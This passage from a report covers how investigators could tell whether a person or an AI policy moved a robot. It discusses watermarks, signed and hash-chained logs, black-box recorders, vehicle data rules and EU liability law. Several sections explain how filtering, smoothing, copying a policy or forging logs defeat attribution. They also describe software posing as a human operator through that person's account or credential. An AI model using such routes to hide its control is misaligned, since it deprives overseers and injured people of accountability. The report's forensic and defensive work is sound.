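| LingBot-VA, one arm | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, one arm | 0.90 | 44% | 100% |
| π0.5, two arms | 0.85 | 23% | 100% |

The last column uses a threshold meant to give false alarms 1 percent of the time. The actual rate on unmarked episodes was 1 percent or lower in three of the four settings, but 2.4 percent for LingBot-VA with two arms. The watermark did little harm to the robots' performance, changing success rates by −4 to +7 percentage points.

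For accident investigation, the single-episode results matter more than the perfect last column, because the kitchen arm knocked over the glass only once. The owner of a suspected stolen policy can run it 16 times and combine the results. The gap between marked and unmarked scores, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of episodes combined. If the gap were 1 for a single episode, the verifier would detect about 9 percent of marks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. With 16 episodes, the gap would be 4 and the verifier would detect about 95 percent. An investigator could run the arm another 15 times to learn which policy is installed, but those runs would not show who was moving it during the accident.

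### Filters, smoothing and copies

Liu and colleagues criticise marks that sit in a narrow frequency band because an adversary can find the band and easily filter it out. To show this, they added a sine-wave mark at 1 to 2 hertz directly to the robots' actions. A filter covering that band cut single-episode detection from 82 to 17 percent for π0.5 and from 95 to 18 percent for LingBot-VA. The figures don't apply to Colored Noise Coherency, because the sine wave was a simpler mark and Colored Noise Coherency's keyed noise can spread over a wider band. The general criticism still applies, since Chang and colleagues' own filter test had a similar result.

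Seed marks also have weaknesses. LingBot-VA's mark survived every change the researchers made to its commands. But with π0.5 on one arm, heavy smoothing reduced detection over 16 episodes to 2 percent, and strong random jitter reduced it to 5 percent. With 64 episodes, detection was only 9 and 17 percent, respectively. The robot still succeeded at about 95 percent of its tasks, so an adversary would lose little. Milder smoothing left detection at 69 percent with 16 episodes and 100 percent with 64. Manufacturers may also weaken the mark unintentionally if they smooth a robot's commands to protect its motors or make it look less jerky.

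The mark also does not carry over to a newly trained copy. Liu and colleagues trained fresh policies to imitate a marked one and ran them with ordinary seeds. The verifier could not tell these copies from unmarked policies, scoring 0.504 and 0.508 where guessing gives 0.5. This follows from the design, because the mark leaves no consistent pattern in the actions for a copy to learn. A cruder mark, which pushed the seed in one of a few fixed directions depending on the robot's position, partly survived copying (scores of 0.74 to 0.87), but it no longer left the distribution unchanged. Chang and colleagues expect copying to remove their mark too, though they did not test it. When the marked policy itself was given some additional training instead of being copied, the verifier still detected the seed mark every time with 16 episodes.

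### What an investigator would need

| | Colored Noise Coherency | Seed watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the robot | Video or motion capture | Executed commands, plus the images and instructions the policy received |
| From the policy's owner | The key and a rough range for the policy's decision rate | The key, the episode number and a working copy of the policy |
| Suitable policies | Policies with random variation, or others with noise added | Policies that generate actions from a random seed |
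| Amount of data in the main tests | 25 to 50 seconds | 16 episodes |

If a neighbour's security camera had filmed the kitchen, Colored Noise Coherency could use the footage even if the robot had burned or the company had deleted its logs. The seed method, however, needs detailed records from the robot, and most of those would come from the company under investigation. An investigator who has them may also have a log of which policy was running, and could then use the watermark to check that log.

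Both methods need the owner's cooperation or a court order, since nobody can look for a mark without its key. A regulator could hold copies of the keys, as Amir and colleagues suggest in proposing a database of certified policies. A match would identify the particular release of a policy, which most of the human-or-machine tests could not do.

### When a person shares control

Suppose the kitchen arm blends the person's command, weighted α, with the policy's command, weighted 1 − α. The policy's command includes the keyed noise ΣW, so the blended command contains (1 − α)ΣW. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the watermark keeps only (1 − α)² of its power, or a quarter at a policy weight of 0.5.

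The table shows how this affects coherency, assuming SINR is 1 when the policy has full control and the other movement and camera noise in the band stay the same.

| Policy's weight | Watermark power | SINR | \|C\|² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 0.0625 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The loss may be smaller than this. Blending also shrinks the rest of the policy's movement, so SINR could stay close to 1 if that movement was the main source of interference and the person steers slowly and smoothly. If video errors are the main source, the table is about right, because blending doesn't shrink them. A person who makes many quick corrections would add interference in the band and lower SINR further.

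Rapid changes in the policy's weight would also spread some of the watermark's power outside its band. Amir and colleagues warn that this happens when the size of the random variation changes quickly, and the weight multiplies the noise in the same way. Under the agreement-based rule in *SAPS*, the policy's weight can drop from over 99 percent to under 1 percent when the person pushes the other way. The watermark would then nearly vanish during the conflict, which may be the moment an investigator cares about most.

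Blending probably interferes even more with the seed watermark. The verifier treats the recorded commands as the policy's output alone, so the person's contribution would act like large, persistent jitter. An investigator with a log of the person's commands and the blending weights could subtract that contribution and recover the policy's command exactly, except for measurement errors, which would double at a weight of 0.5. But an investigator who trusts that log already knows how the two commands were mixed.

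If the software adds the noise after blending, the mark keeps its full strength whatever the weights, but it shows only that the company's control software was running, because it would appear even if a person had supplied the whole movement. The same ambiguity arises under policy shaping, where the person's command is one of the policy's inputs, because the mark keeps its full strength however much of the movement that input determined.

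Both methods also have trouble showing who was in control at a particular moment. Suppose a marked policy controls the arm for 45 seconds and a person takes over for the last five, during which the glass falls. A test on the whole 50-second recording would probably find the mark, which would make the policy seem responsible. A test on the last five seconds alone would have too little data to be reliable, because the real robots needed six to ten seconds even in the easier message task. With the seed method, the owner marks only a few chunks per episode, so the chunk in which the glass fell may be unmarked.

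### When there is no mark

Failing to find a watermark doesn't show that a person was in control. The arm may have been running another company's policy, a release from before the owner began watermarking, or an unmarked copy. The watermark may also have been present but undetectable because the video was too short or the smoothing too heavy.

Suppose that before testing, an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the marked policy was moving the arm, a 30 percent chance that a person was and a 20 percent chance that an unmarked policy was. The test detects 95 percent of marks and gives false alarms 1 percent of the time. If it detects nothing, the chance that the marked policy was in control falls to about 5 percent, while the chance that a person was rises to 57 percent and the chance that an unmarked policy was rises to 38 percent. The odds between a person and an unmarked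 policy stay at three to two because neither carries a mark.

A company could get positive evidence of human control by also marking the operator's commands, using a different key. If both marks had the same known strength, comparing them might reveal the weights. For example, if the person had a quarter of the weight and the policy three-quarters, the person's mark would have a ninth of the power of the policy's. This is an inference from the blending calculation. However, the added noise would make the operator's movements slightly less precise. The mark would also identify only the operator's control channel, so an AI sending commands through that channel would get the same mark.

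### Marks that someone has forged

Chang and colleagues point out that their method proves only that a message came from someone who had the key. Anyone who can detect the mark can also produce it, including an auditor, a former employee or an intruder who has stolen the key. A company that had its supplier's key could add the supplier's noise to a robot that an employee was steering, and then blame the supplier's policy for an accident. The method also doesn't tie a mark to a date, so old footage of the robot still passes the test. Chang and colleagues suggest making the noise depend on the time as well as the key.

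An attacker may be able to forge a watermark without stealing the key. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when a software agent's marks depend on situations that recur, an observer can learn the pattern from logs and produce new behaviour that appears to be the owner's. The seed method should make this harder because its episode number changes.

Searching through keys can also produce a false match. At one threshold Liu and colleagues measured, one wrong key in 1,000 passed the test over 16 episodes, so someone who tried about 1,000 random keys could expect to find one that seemed to fit. An expert witness should therefore have to name the key before running the test. Liu and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on their method in legal settings, because its error rates come from experiments rather than a cryptographic proof. *TrajMark*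 (2026), which describes a watermark for coding agents' action records, likewise treats such marks as a complement to cryptographic logs, which can give stronger protection against replayed records and later denials.

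## Can signed commands and logs prove who was in control?

A watermark detector must infer a policy's contribution from the robot's movement. A log can record that contribution directly, along with the operator's command, the rule that combined the two and the command that reached the motors. Cryptography can make later changes to the log easy to detect. With a complete log, an investigator could establish which operator account and policy shaped the kitchen arm's movement when it hit the glass. But the log would not prove who was using the account, or that the company had recorded the events truthfully.

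### From login to motor

Suppose an operator starts a shift by logging in with a password and a security key plugged into their computer. The company's server checks both and opens a session, during which the arm accepts commands from that computer. When the operator moves the hand controller, the computer sends a command with the session number and a sequence number. The arm's computer checks the command, gets a second command from the policy, blends the two and applies its safety limits. The motors then move the arm, and the encoders measure the movement.

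An investigator needs a record of each step and a link between each record and the next. Without those links, accurate login and motor records show only that the operator was at work and that the arm moved.

The operator's computer signs a command by using a private key, which is a secret number, to calculate a digital signature from the command's exact content. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the command has changed. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed the command. It doesn't prove that the command is new, so the signature should also cover the session and sequence numbers, and the robot should refuse repeats.

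Many real-time systems replace the digital signature with a message authentication code, a faster check based on one secret that both ends share. This lets the arm reject an outsider's commands, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute. The arm's computer has the same secret as the operator's, so a company that controls the arm could have produced the code itself.

Hashes protect the order and content of a log. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same one. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a logging system for robots, calculates the hash of record i as

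hᵢ = SHA256(C(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ))

Here uᵢ is the new information about the robot and its surroundings, vᵢ is the version of the record format, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash. C writes these three values in a standard layout, and SHA256 is a widely used hash function. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. The software checks the whole chain before adding a record, and anyone reading the log can find the first record that fails the check.

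Someone who can replace the whole file can recalculate every hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a defence for robots controlled by language models, therefore proposes signing the latest hash at intervals or depositing it with a separate trusted service. If a company deposits a hash once a minute and the glass falls 12 seconds after a deposit, the company still has 48 seconds to rewrite the record of the accident unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems could make a deposit after every privileged action.

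A trusted timestamp proves that a log existed by a certain time. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, a company sends a hash of the log to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never sees the log itself, so a false record can also get a genuine timestamp.

Remote attestation provides evidence about the software on the robot. As the robot starts, a protected chip stores hashes of the programs that load. An outside verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes, so the verifier can reject an old report. If the hashes cover the policy's file, the report can show which version loaded. It can't show that this version was safe, that nobody exploited a flaw in it after start-up, or who was steering. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) cites research designs that add attestation to the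 Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework, using such chips or protected areas of a processor.

### One second at the kitchen table

The table shows an invented log of the second in which the arm hits the glass. The arm starts 4.5 centimetres from the glass, and positive speeds are toward it. The values stay the same throughout.

| Field | Logged value |
|---|---|
| Operator session | Session 4182, opened with operator 27's security key |
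| Human command | +10 cm/s |
| Policy version | 3.2, with the hash of its file |
| Policy output | −2 cm/s |
| Human's weight | 0.75 |
| Safety override | Speed limit of 5 cm/s, active |
| Final command | +5 cm/s |
| Measured movement | +4.8 cm/s |
| Clock error | Up to 20 milliseconds between the operator's computer and the arm |

The blended command is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7 cm/s, which the safety limit cuts to 5 cm/s. The arm actually moves at 4.8 cm/s and reaches the glass after 0.94 seconds.

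If the operator's command had been zero and the weights had stayed the same, the blend would have been −0.5 cm/s and the arm would have backed away. With a policy command of zero instead, the blend would have been 7.5 cm/s and the limit would still have cut it to 5, so the policy's command was in the right direction but made no difference to the arm's speed. The safety limit delayed the collision by about a quarter of a second but did not prevent it.

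Suppose the operator's computer also recorded that the operator pressed the stop button at 0.90 seconds. If the clock error was at most 20 milliseconds, the operator pressed it between 20 and 60 milliseconds before contact. If commands took 120 milliseconds to cross the network, the stop command arrived after contact.

An investigator who loses one of these fields loses the answer to a particular question:

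| Missing field | What the investigator can't establish |
|---|---|
| Operator session | Whose account sent the push |
| Human command | How hard the operator pushed, since any speed from about 7.3 cm/s up fits the rest |
| Policy version | Which policy was running, and so which one to rerun |
| Policy output | Whether the policy was pulling the arm back or pushing it forward |
| Human's weight | How the software divided control, since any weight from 0.58 to 1 fits |
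| Safety override | Why the arm got a command of 5 cm/s when the blend was 7 |
| Final command | Whether the motors received the command that the rules called for |
| Measured movement | Whether the arm did what the command told it to do |
| Clock error | Whether the operator pressed stop before or after the glass fell |

Some of these gaps exist because the 5 cm/s limit reduces many different blended commands to the same speed. If each record included one more number, the blended command before the limit is applied, an investigator could use it to calculate a missing human command, policy output or weight from the other two.

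### A surgical robot that obeyed strangers

A complete log can still list commands under the wrong person's name if the robot doesn't check where they come from. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) describes security tests on the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. While an operator was using the robot to move blocks in an exercise, the researchers took control of it over the network, and it stopped following the operator's commands. They could do this because the robot accepted valid commands from any source. If its log had listed the researchers' commands under the operator's name, the hijacking would have looked like an ordinary session.

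Operators may not notice such interference. In another test, the researchers altered commands on their way to the robot while five people did the exercise. All five finished, and they generally adapted within about a second and a half. The participants knew an attack might come, yet one seemed not to notice it.

*To Make a Robot Secure* recommends that any robot operated over a public network at least authenticate every message in both directions. Authenticating the messages sent back to the operator matters for attribution too, because if an intruder falsified the images or touch feedback reaching a surgeon, the surgeon might injure a patient with genuine, correctly signed commands.

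### Does signing slow the robot down?

Yan and colleagues, who proposed recognising operators by how they move, argued that encrypting commands and checking signatures could add delay and make a remote robot harder to use. An experiment in *To Make a Robot Secure* supports their concern about delay. Three people took about five times as long on average to move blocks when the researchers added varying delays of up to 700 milliseconds.

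Security measures seem to add far less than that. When the Raven II researchers encrypted all data between the operator and the robot on an average computer, processor use did not rise noticeably, and memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes. They still warned that many existing security methods would be impractical for remote surgery, especially for video, because of the amount of data.

*Cyber-Secure Teleoperation With Encrypted Four-Channel Bilateral Control* (2023) reports that encryption added an average of 1.9 milliseconds of computing time to a 20-millisecond control cycle in a system where the operator's arm and a remote arm exchange movements and forces. The researchers encrypted the controller itself, so the figure doesn't measure the time a signature would add, but it shows that a demanding form of protection can fit into a control loop.

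The network usually adds much more delay. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), operators steered a guidewire under network conditions with median one-way command delays of 8 to 392 milliseconds. Another 1.9 milliseconds would be noticeable at the low end and trivial at the high end. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) lists signal filtering, the robot's own response and the video feed as the main sources of delay in teleoperation.

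Yan and colleagues' objection is stronger for fast control loops. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), some control messages in four-legged robots are sent 100 to 1,000 times a second. At 1,000 a second, each cycle lasts one millisecond, so a step that takes 1.9 milliseconds would not fit. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested the security extensions of DDS, the messaging standard that the current version of ROS uses, and found that they added a fixed overhead to each message, which mattered most for small ones. Protecting messages in batches reduced the overhead.

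Signing in batches suits a patient monitor better than a robot's live commands. At 100 commands a second, the first command in a batch of ten would wait 90 milliseconds for the last. But a signature meant as evidence doesn't have to delay the robot. The arm could check each live command with a fast shared-key code, execute it immediately and sign the log once a second. If the arm lost power, at most the last second of records would be unsigned.

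Inconvenience may be a bigger obstacle than delay. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that teams often go without ROS's security features because setting them up and managing their certificates is so burdensome. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that running these features inside a virtual private network, a second layer of encryption, puts the greatest load on the computer.

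### Black boxes for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that it would store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that investigators could find out why the robot had made a wrong decision. What the box should record, how often, for how long and with what privacy protection were still open questions.

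*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) added details to the box's design. The box would store time-stamped data in a rugged unit and overwrite the oldest records when full. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's crash recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The box would record what the sensors detected, what the motors did and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. In this design, the robot's own AI turns sensor data into commands, so a telepresence robot's box would also need to store the operator's session and commands.

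*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for a robot's data recorder, which could be a device or a piece of software. The team tested the idea with staged accidents, including one with a wearable robot, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers acted out the accident. Other volunteers, playing investigators, interviewed the wearer and witnesses and compared their accounts with the recorded data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. After an accident with an avatar robot, investigators would also have to find out who or what had been moving it.

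Newer research systems record how each command was produced. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller for injecting a drug beneath the retina. A neural network proposes a movement, and fixed rules then remove whatever the current stage of the procedure forbids. For example, they remove sideways movement once the controller has accepted the needle's line of entry. The log stores the network's proposal, each later version of it and the final command.

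From this log, You and colleagues recalculated all 96,350 commands in their test exactly. They also switched off one rule at a time in 1,996 cases where a rule had affected the command, and each time the command changed in the direction they had predicted. An investigator could use the same method to find out whether a safety rule had mattered in an accident.

The results also show why recording the network's output isn't enough. When You and colleagues added the rules to another network without retraining it, the share of procedures completed rose from 12 to 90 percent. That network's proposals alone would have been a very poor record of what the system did.

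No human operator shared control in these tests. Exact replay also doesn't protect against forgery, because someone could alter the recorded inputs, recalculate everything after them, and get a log that replays perfectly. A replayable log therefore still needs signatures and hashes.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Lawmakers have gone further with vehicles than with other robots. According to *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, by the British transport research company TRL, an ordinary car's event data recorder typically saves data only if a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. Such a recorder might have saved nothing when a Tesla robotaxi under remote support hit a tree stump in Houston at 2 mph.

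The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, require a log of certain events even when there is no crash, including each request from the driving system to a remote operator and each request or input that comes back. Every entry needs a date, time, position and software version, and the storage must be protected against manipulation. If these rules had applied to the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, its log would have recorded that the car sent a question and received a reply before it moved.

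The rules do not require the log to record the operator's identity or the content of the reply, although each entry must give a reason "as appropriate". The clock may also be wrong by up to a second, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. The car's log must show the order of entries that have the same time, but an investigator comparing it with the remote centre's log might not be able to tell whether an operator acted before or after a collision.

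A busy robotaxi could also fill the log quickly, after which new entries replace the oldest. The EU recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates with six months of use, or about 14 a day. A question to a remote operator and the reply take up two, so seven exchanges a day would use all 14 even if the car logged nothing else.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted global requirements for automated driving (UN News, 2026). The requirements include a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) in each vehicle. One of the two resulting texts, draft Regulation 185, is not yet final. A notice dated July 30 gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The other text covers countries including the United States, but would not automatically change US law, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone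 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft that Sidley described requires protection against unauthorised access and manipulation, and data in standard formats that investigators can retrieve.

According to a summary of the UN's guidance by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a DSSAD should record when the automated system switches on or off and when it falls back to a safe response, with more detailed data around a collision. TRL adds the vehicle operator's status and control inputs. The working group also agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Those images would often miss what a remote operator was looking at when giving advice, since a car may act on the advice much later.

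The UN text refers to remote activity 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to an April 2026 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal is for the UN to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without those definitions, two manufacturers could record the same small input from an operator differently.

CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, wants the UN to limit how much data manufacturers must keep. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), it warns that excessive retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. That objection is reasonable for additional video, but not for more detailed records of who was in control, which take up little space. If the kitchen arm logged 20 records a second at 500 bytes each, an eight-hour shift would take up less than 300 megabytes.

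### The person behind the key

A valid signature from operator 27's key doesn't prove that operator 27 was moving the arm, because a colleague or an intruder may have used the key. Yan and colleagues therefore wanted to keep checking the operator's movements after login. A company can make keys harder to misuse by storing them in hardware that requires a fingerprint, but someone else could take over the controls after the scan.

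Software could also send commands through a human operator's account. The log would then show a valid session and valid signatures, and it would wrongly record the commands as human. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), which deals with AI agents in business software, argues that reviewers need to know "whose account, which client" an action used, as well as who acted. For a robot, the client is the program that sends the operator's commands. Remote attestation could show that the operator's computer was running the approved program, which accepts input only from a hand controller, but a machine could still be moving the controller.

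The robot's measurements can also be false. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that the security features of ROS protect data once they enter the messaging system, but do not establish that the data match the robot's physical state. If a faulty or compromised encoder reports that the arm stayed still when it moved, the arm's computer will sign that report like any other. Footage from a separate camera, such as a neighbour's security camera, would be better evidence of whether the arm moved.

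A true and complete log of commands may also leave out the person who set the goal. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example from software in which one AI agent passes a task to another. The log records what the second agent did, but not that the first had started the task. Similarly, the kitchen arm's log shows operator 27 pushing toward the glass at 10 cm/s, but not the supervisor who had just told all the operators to work twice as fast.

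*AUDITA* (2026) proposes that planning programs, robot controllers and human supervisors sign the instructions they send one another, so that an investigator could trace a movement back to whoever asked for it. But the system can't record instructions given outside the official channel, for example by phone, and a supervisor who expects trouble has a reason to give them that way.

### Who keeps the log?

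Hashes and signatures are little help if the company under suspicion holds all the keys. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this criticism of an Amazon logging service, whose customers can check that a log is intact only if they trust Amazon, which runs the service. If a robot company runs its own log and is a party to the dispute, a court may be able to order it to hand over the log, but the company could have prepared a second version.

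*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defence against a dishonest operator who shows different logs to different people. Several independent witnesses sign the log's latest hash at regular checkpoints, and a reader accepts only a version with their signatures. For home robots, the witnesses could be an insurer, a regulator and a consumer group. They would receive only hashes, so they would learn nothing about the household.

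Witnesses can't tell whether the records were true when the company made them. A company that planned ahead could log every command from the policy as the operator's. Faking records is harder if different parties hold the keys. If only the operator's security key can sign human commands and only a chip in the arm can sign measured movements, the company would need both the key and the chip to fabricate one second of consistent records.

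A hash also can't restore a lost record. If the company deleted the log, the witnesses could prove that it had existed but not what it contained. To guard against that, the company would have to store an encrypted copy elsewhere and give someone else the means to decrypt it.

Independent checks can cover part of a log without the company handing over the whole day's records. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. A trusted party stores only that last hash. To prove that a record belongs to the log, the company supplies the record and one hash from each level of the tree. The kitchen arm's eight-hour shift would contain 576,000 records, so proving that one of them belongs would take about 20 hashes. The investigator could check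 the second in which the glass fell without seeing what the family did for the rest of the day.

### Credentials that protect operators

A personhood credential lets someone prove that they are a real person without revealing which one. An issuer checks the person once, perhaps face to face, and gives them a digital credential. An avatar robot could require one at login and tell a patient that a person had opened the session. That would make it harder to run a hundred robots with AI under the names of invented staff. But the credential only shows that a person obtained it. Its holder could log in and let an AI talk to the patient, or rent the credential to someone else. Asking for it again at random moments would make this harder but not impossible.

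Personhood credentials alone would also leave an investigator with no one to question. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in China's national identity system for AI agents that tries to provide both anonymity and accountability. An agent signs its actions with its own key, and an official credential ties that key to a person. The scheme splits knowledge of that link so that the agent can remain anonymous in everyday use. It covers only actions that carry a signature or a verified credential, so investigators would need ordinary evidence for any other harm.

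A robot company that shows households a staff number instead of a name could adapt this method for its operators. The number would change with every visit, the company would know which number had controlled which robot, and an outside body would know which name belonged to each number. If a glass were broken, the company and the outside body would have to combine their records to identify the operator. This protection would be weaker in a small company, where the manager would usually know who had been working that afternoon.

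Privacy rules can also remove evidence. When someone retrieves an automated vehicle's data together with its crash recorder's, EU rules exclude the date, the time and anything that identifies the vehicle, its owner or its user. The entries show only how long before or after the crash each event occurred. This protects people from tracking, but an investigator would have to match the data to a remote operator's session by other means. Similarly, according to the UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle's display should show when automated driving was activated or deactivated, but data-protection rules restrict access to the exact times.

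Detailed command logs would also give an employer more data for profiling its operators. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only what investigators need. Nobody knows in advance which second they will need, so a company could keep everything for a few weeks and then delete whatever no one had asked about. Operators could keep their own copies of the signed hashes, which would help them if the company later produced a log containing a push they never made.

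## Who is legally responsible for a remotely operated or AI-assisted robot?

A reliable log may show who or what moved a robot, but it doesn't determine who must pay for the harm. A court can hold a company liable for a movement that one of its workers made and excuse the worker. How much a victim must prove about who was in control ranges from a detailed account to almost nothing.

Suppose a plumber is working in a house where a humanoid robot is carrying laundry. At the top of the stairs, the robot turns and its arm hits the plumber, who falls, breaks a wrist and damages a pipe-inspection camera beyond use. A contractor in another country was steering the robot while software controlled its speed and the position of its arms. The robot's maker had hired the contractor and bought the software from a supplier. The owner of the house had booked the session.

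### What the plumber would have to prove

The plumber could bring a negligence claim, which in English law means showing that the defendant owed the plumber a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Proof that the contractor was moving the controls would not be enough, because a court would also need to know what the contractor could see, how delayed the video was, and what they could reasonably expect the policy to do. Turning the robot was probably careless if the plumber had been in plain view for three seconds, but the contractor might have controlled the whole turn without being negligent if the plumber had stepped out of a doorway that the cameras didn't cover.

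People who never touched the controls can be negligent too. The maker may have trained the contractor badly or let the robot work on stairs over a slow connection. The owner may have known that the robot kept hitting people on the landing and booked the session anyway. A negligence claim against either of them doesn't depend much on who was in control when the arm hit the plumber.

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer was careful. The victim doesn't always have to identify the employee. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient was treated for two stiff fingers at an English hospital and left with four stiff fingers. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable although the patient could not show which member of staff had been careless. A robot company could likewise be liable even if the victim cannot show which of two employees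 was steering.

The plumber's claim is harder to win because the operator is a contractor. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that Barclays Bank was not liable for alleged assaults by a self-employed doctor who had examined job applicants for it. But courts look at the real working relationship, so a "contractor" who works fixed shifts under the maker's orders may still be enough like an employee for the maker to be liable. The operator's working terms could therefore matter more to the claim than a recording of the operator's hand movements.

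A product liability claim does not require proof of negligence, but the plumber would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Who controlled the robot matters because an operator's mistake is not in itself a defect.

Proof of who was steering matters most when an individual is prosecuted. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that this person did what the law forbids, usually with a particular state of mind. Evidence that makes it 80 percent likely that the contractor was steering could help the plumber win a civil claim, but it should not be enough to convict the contractor. Prosecuting a company can be easier. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people outside their workforce as far as is reasonably practicable, and an accused employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A prosecutor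 might succeed by showing that the company used robots on stairs without a working emergency stop, regardless of who was steering.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The published text originally said December 9, but an official correction, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026), changed it to December 8. A robot that reached the market earlier stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2027.

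A software update might bring an old robot under the new rules, because a substantial modification counts as making a new product available at the time of the modification. This might happen if an update gave the robot the ability to climb stairs and its maker had not foreseen this in the original risk assessment.

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law. The German parliament passed its version in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive does not normally give one private party a right to sue another until a country has implemented it. A plumber in Austria might therefore have to rely on older Austrian law, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive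 where they can, or seek compensation from the state for acting late.

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. If the policy was defective, the plumber could claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the policy's supplier. The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the maker's instructions. For example, the policy and the contractor might each have sent a safe command, but the maker's blending rule combined the two into a movement that caused a collision.

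**Remote operation.** The Directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a "digital service" as a component of the robot if the maker controls the service and the robot can't perform one of its functions without it. The Directive's example is a voice assistant that controls other products. The software that carries the contractor's commands probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether the contractor's judgement does. One could argue that the operator is a component of a robot that can't fold laundry without one, and that a careless operator therefore makes the robot defective. But the words "digital service" better fit a narrower reading that covers only the software. On that reading, the plumber would need a negligence claim for careless steering.

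This gap may be smaller than it looks, because a robot can be defective if it lets an operator's mistake hurt someone. It must provide the safety the public is entitled to expect, including during foreseeable misuse, such as when a user fails to concentrate. The plumber could argue that a safe robot would slow down near a person regardless of the operator's commands. If the court agreed, the plumber's claim would hardly depend on who had been steering.

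A robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can be defective, even though the internet provider's service is not a component of the robot. The maker can't reduce its liability to the plumber by blaming an intruder who exploited a defect, such as the robot accepting commands from anyone. But if the maker supplied a security update and the owner didn't install it, the maker would have a defence to the claim that it had failed to supply the update, though not necessarily to a claim that the robot was unsafe from the start.

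**Damage.** The Directive covers the injury to the plumber's wrist, but not the damage to the camera if the plumber used it only for work. The plumber would need another kind of claim to recover the cost of the camera, so evidence that the contractor was careless could still be useful.

### Getting evidence from the company

Once the plumber has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence clearly, for example by turning thousands of log entries into a timeline that the plumber's lawyer can follow.

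If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes this if the plumber shows that the robot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. The European Parliament and Council apply this presumption to a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. A fully automated car without the event log that EU rules require could therefore be presumed defective. Visitors to people's homes would benefit more from this presumption if lawmakers required home robots to record who was controlling them.

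A court can presume that a defect caused the damage in two situations. The first is when the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. The second is when the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving the case, for example because it depends on how an AI works. The plumber would then have to show only that a defect, its link to the injury, or both were likely, and would not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can try to rebut any presumption.

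None of these rules creates a presumption that the policy, rather than the contractor, moved the arm. If the maker refuses to hand over its logs and the court presumes a defect, the maker could still argue that the contractor's carelessness alone caused the fall. But it would have to either make that argument without the logs or produce them.

The disclosure rule also leaves a gap if a foreign staffing company holds the session records. The rule covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, while national law governs disclosure by third parties, so the plumber might have to ask a foreign court for the most useful evidence.

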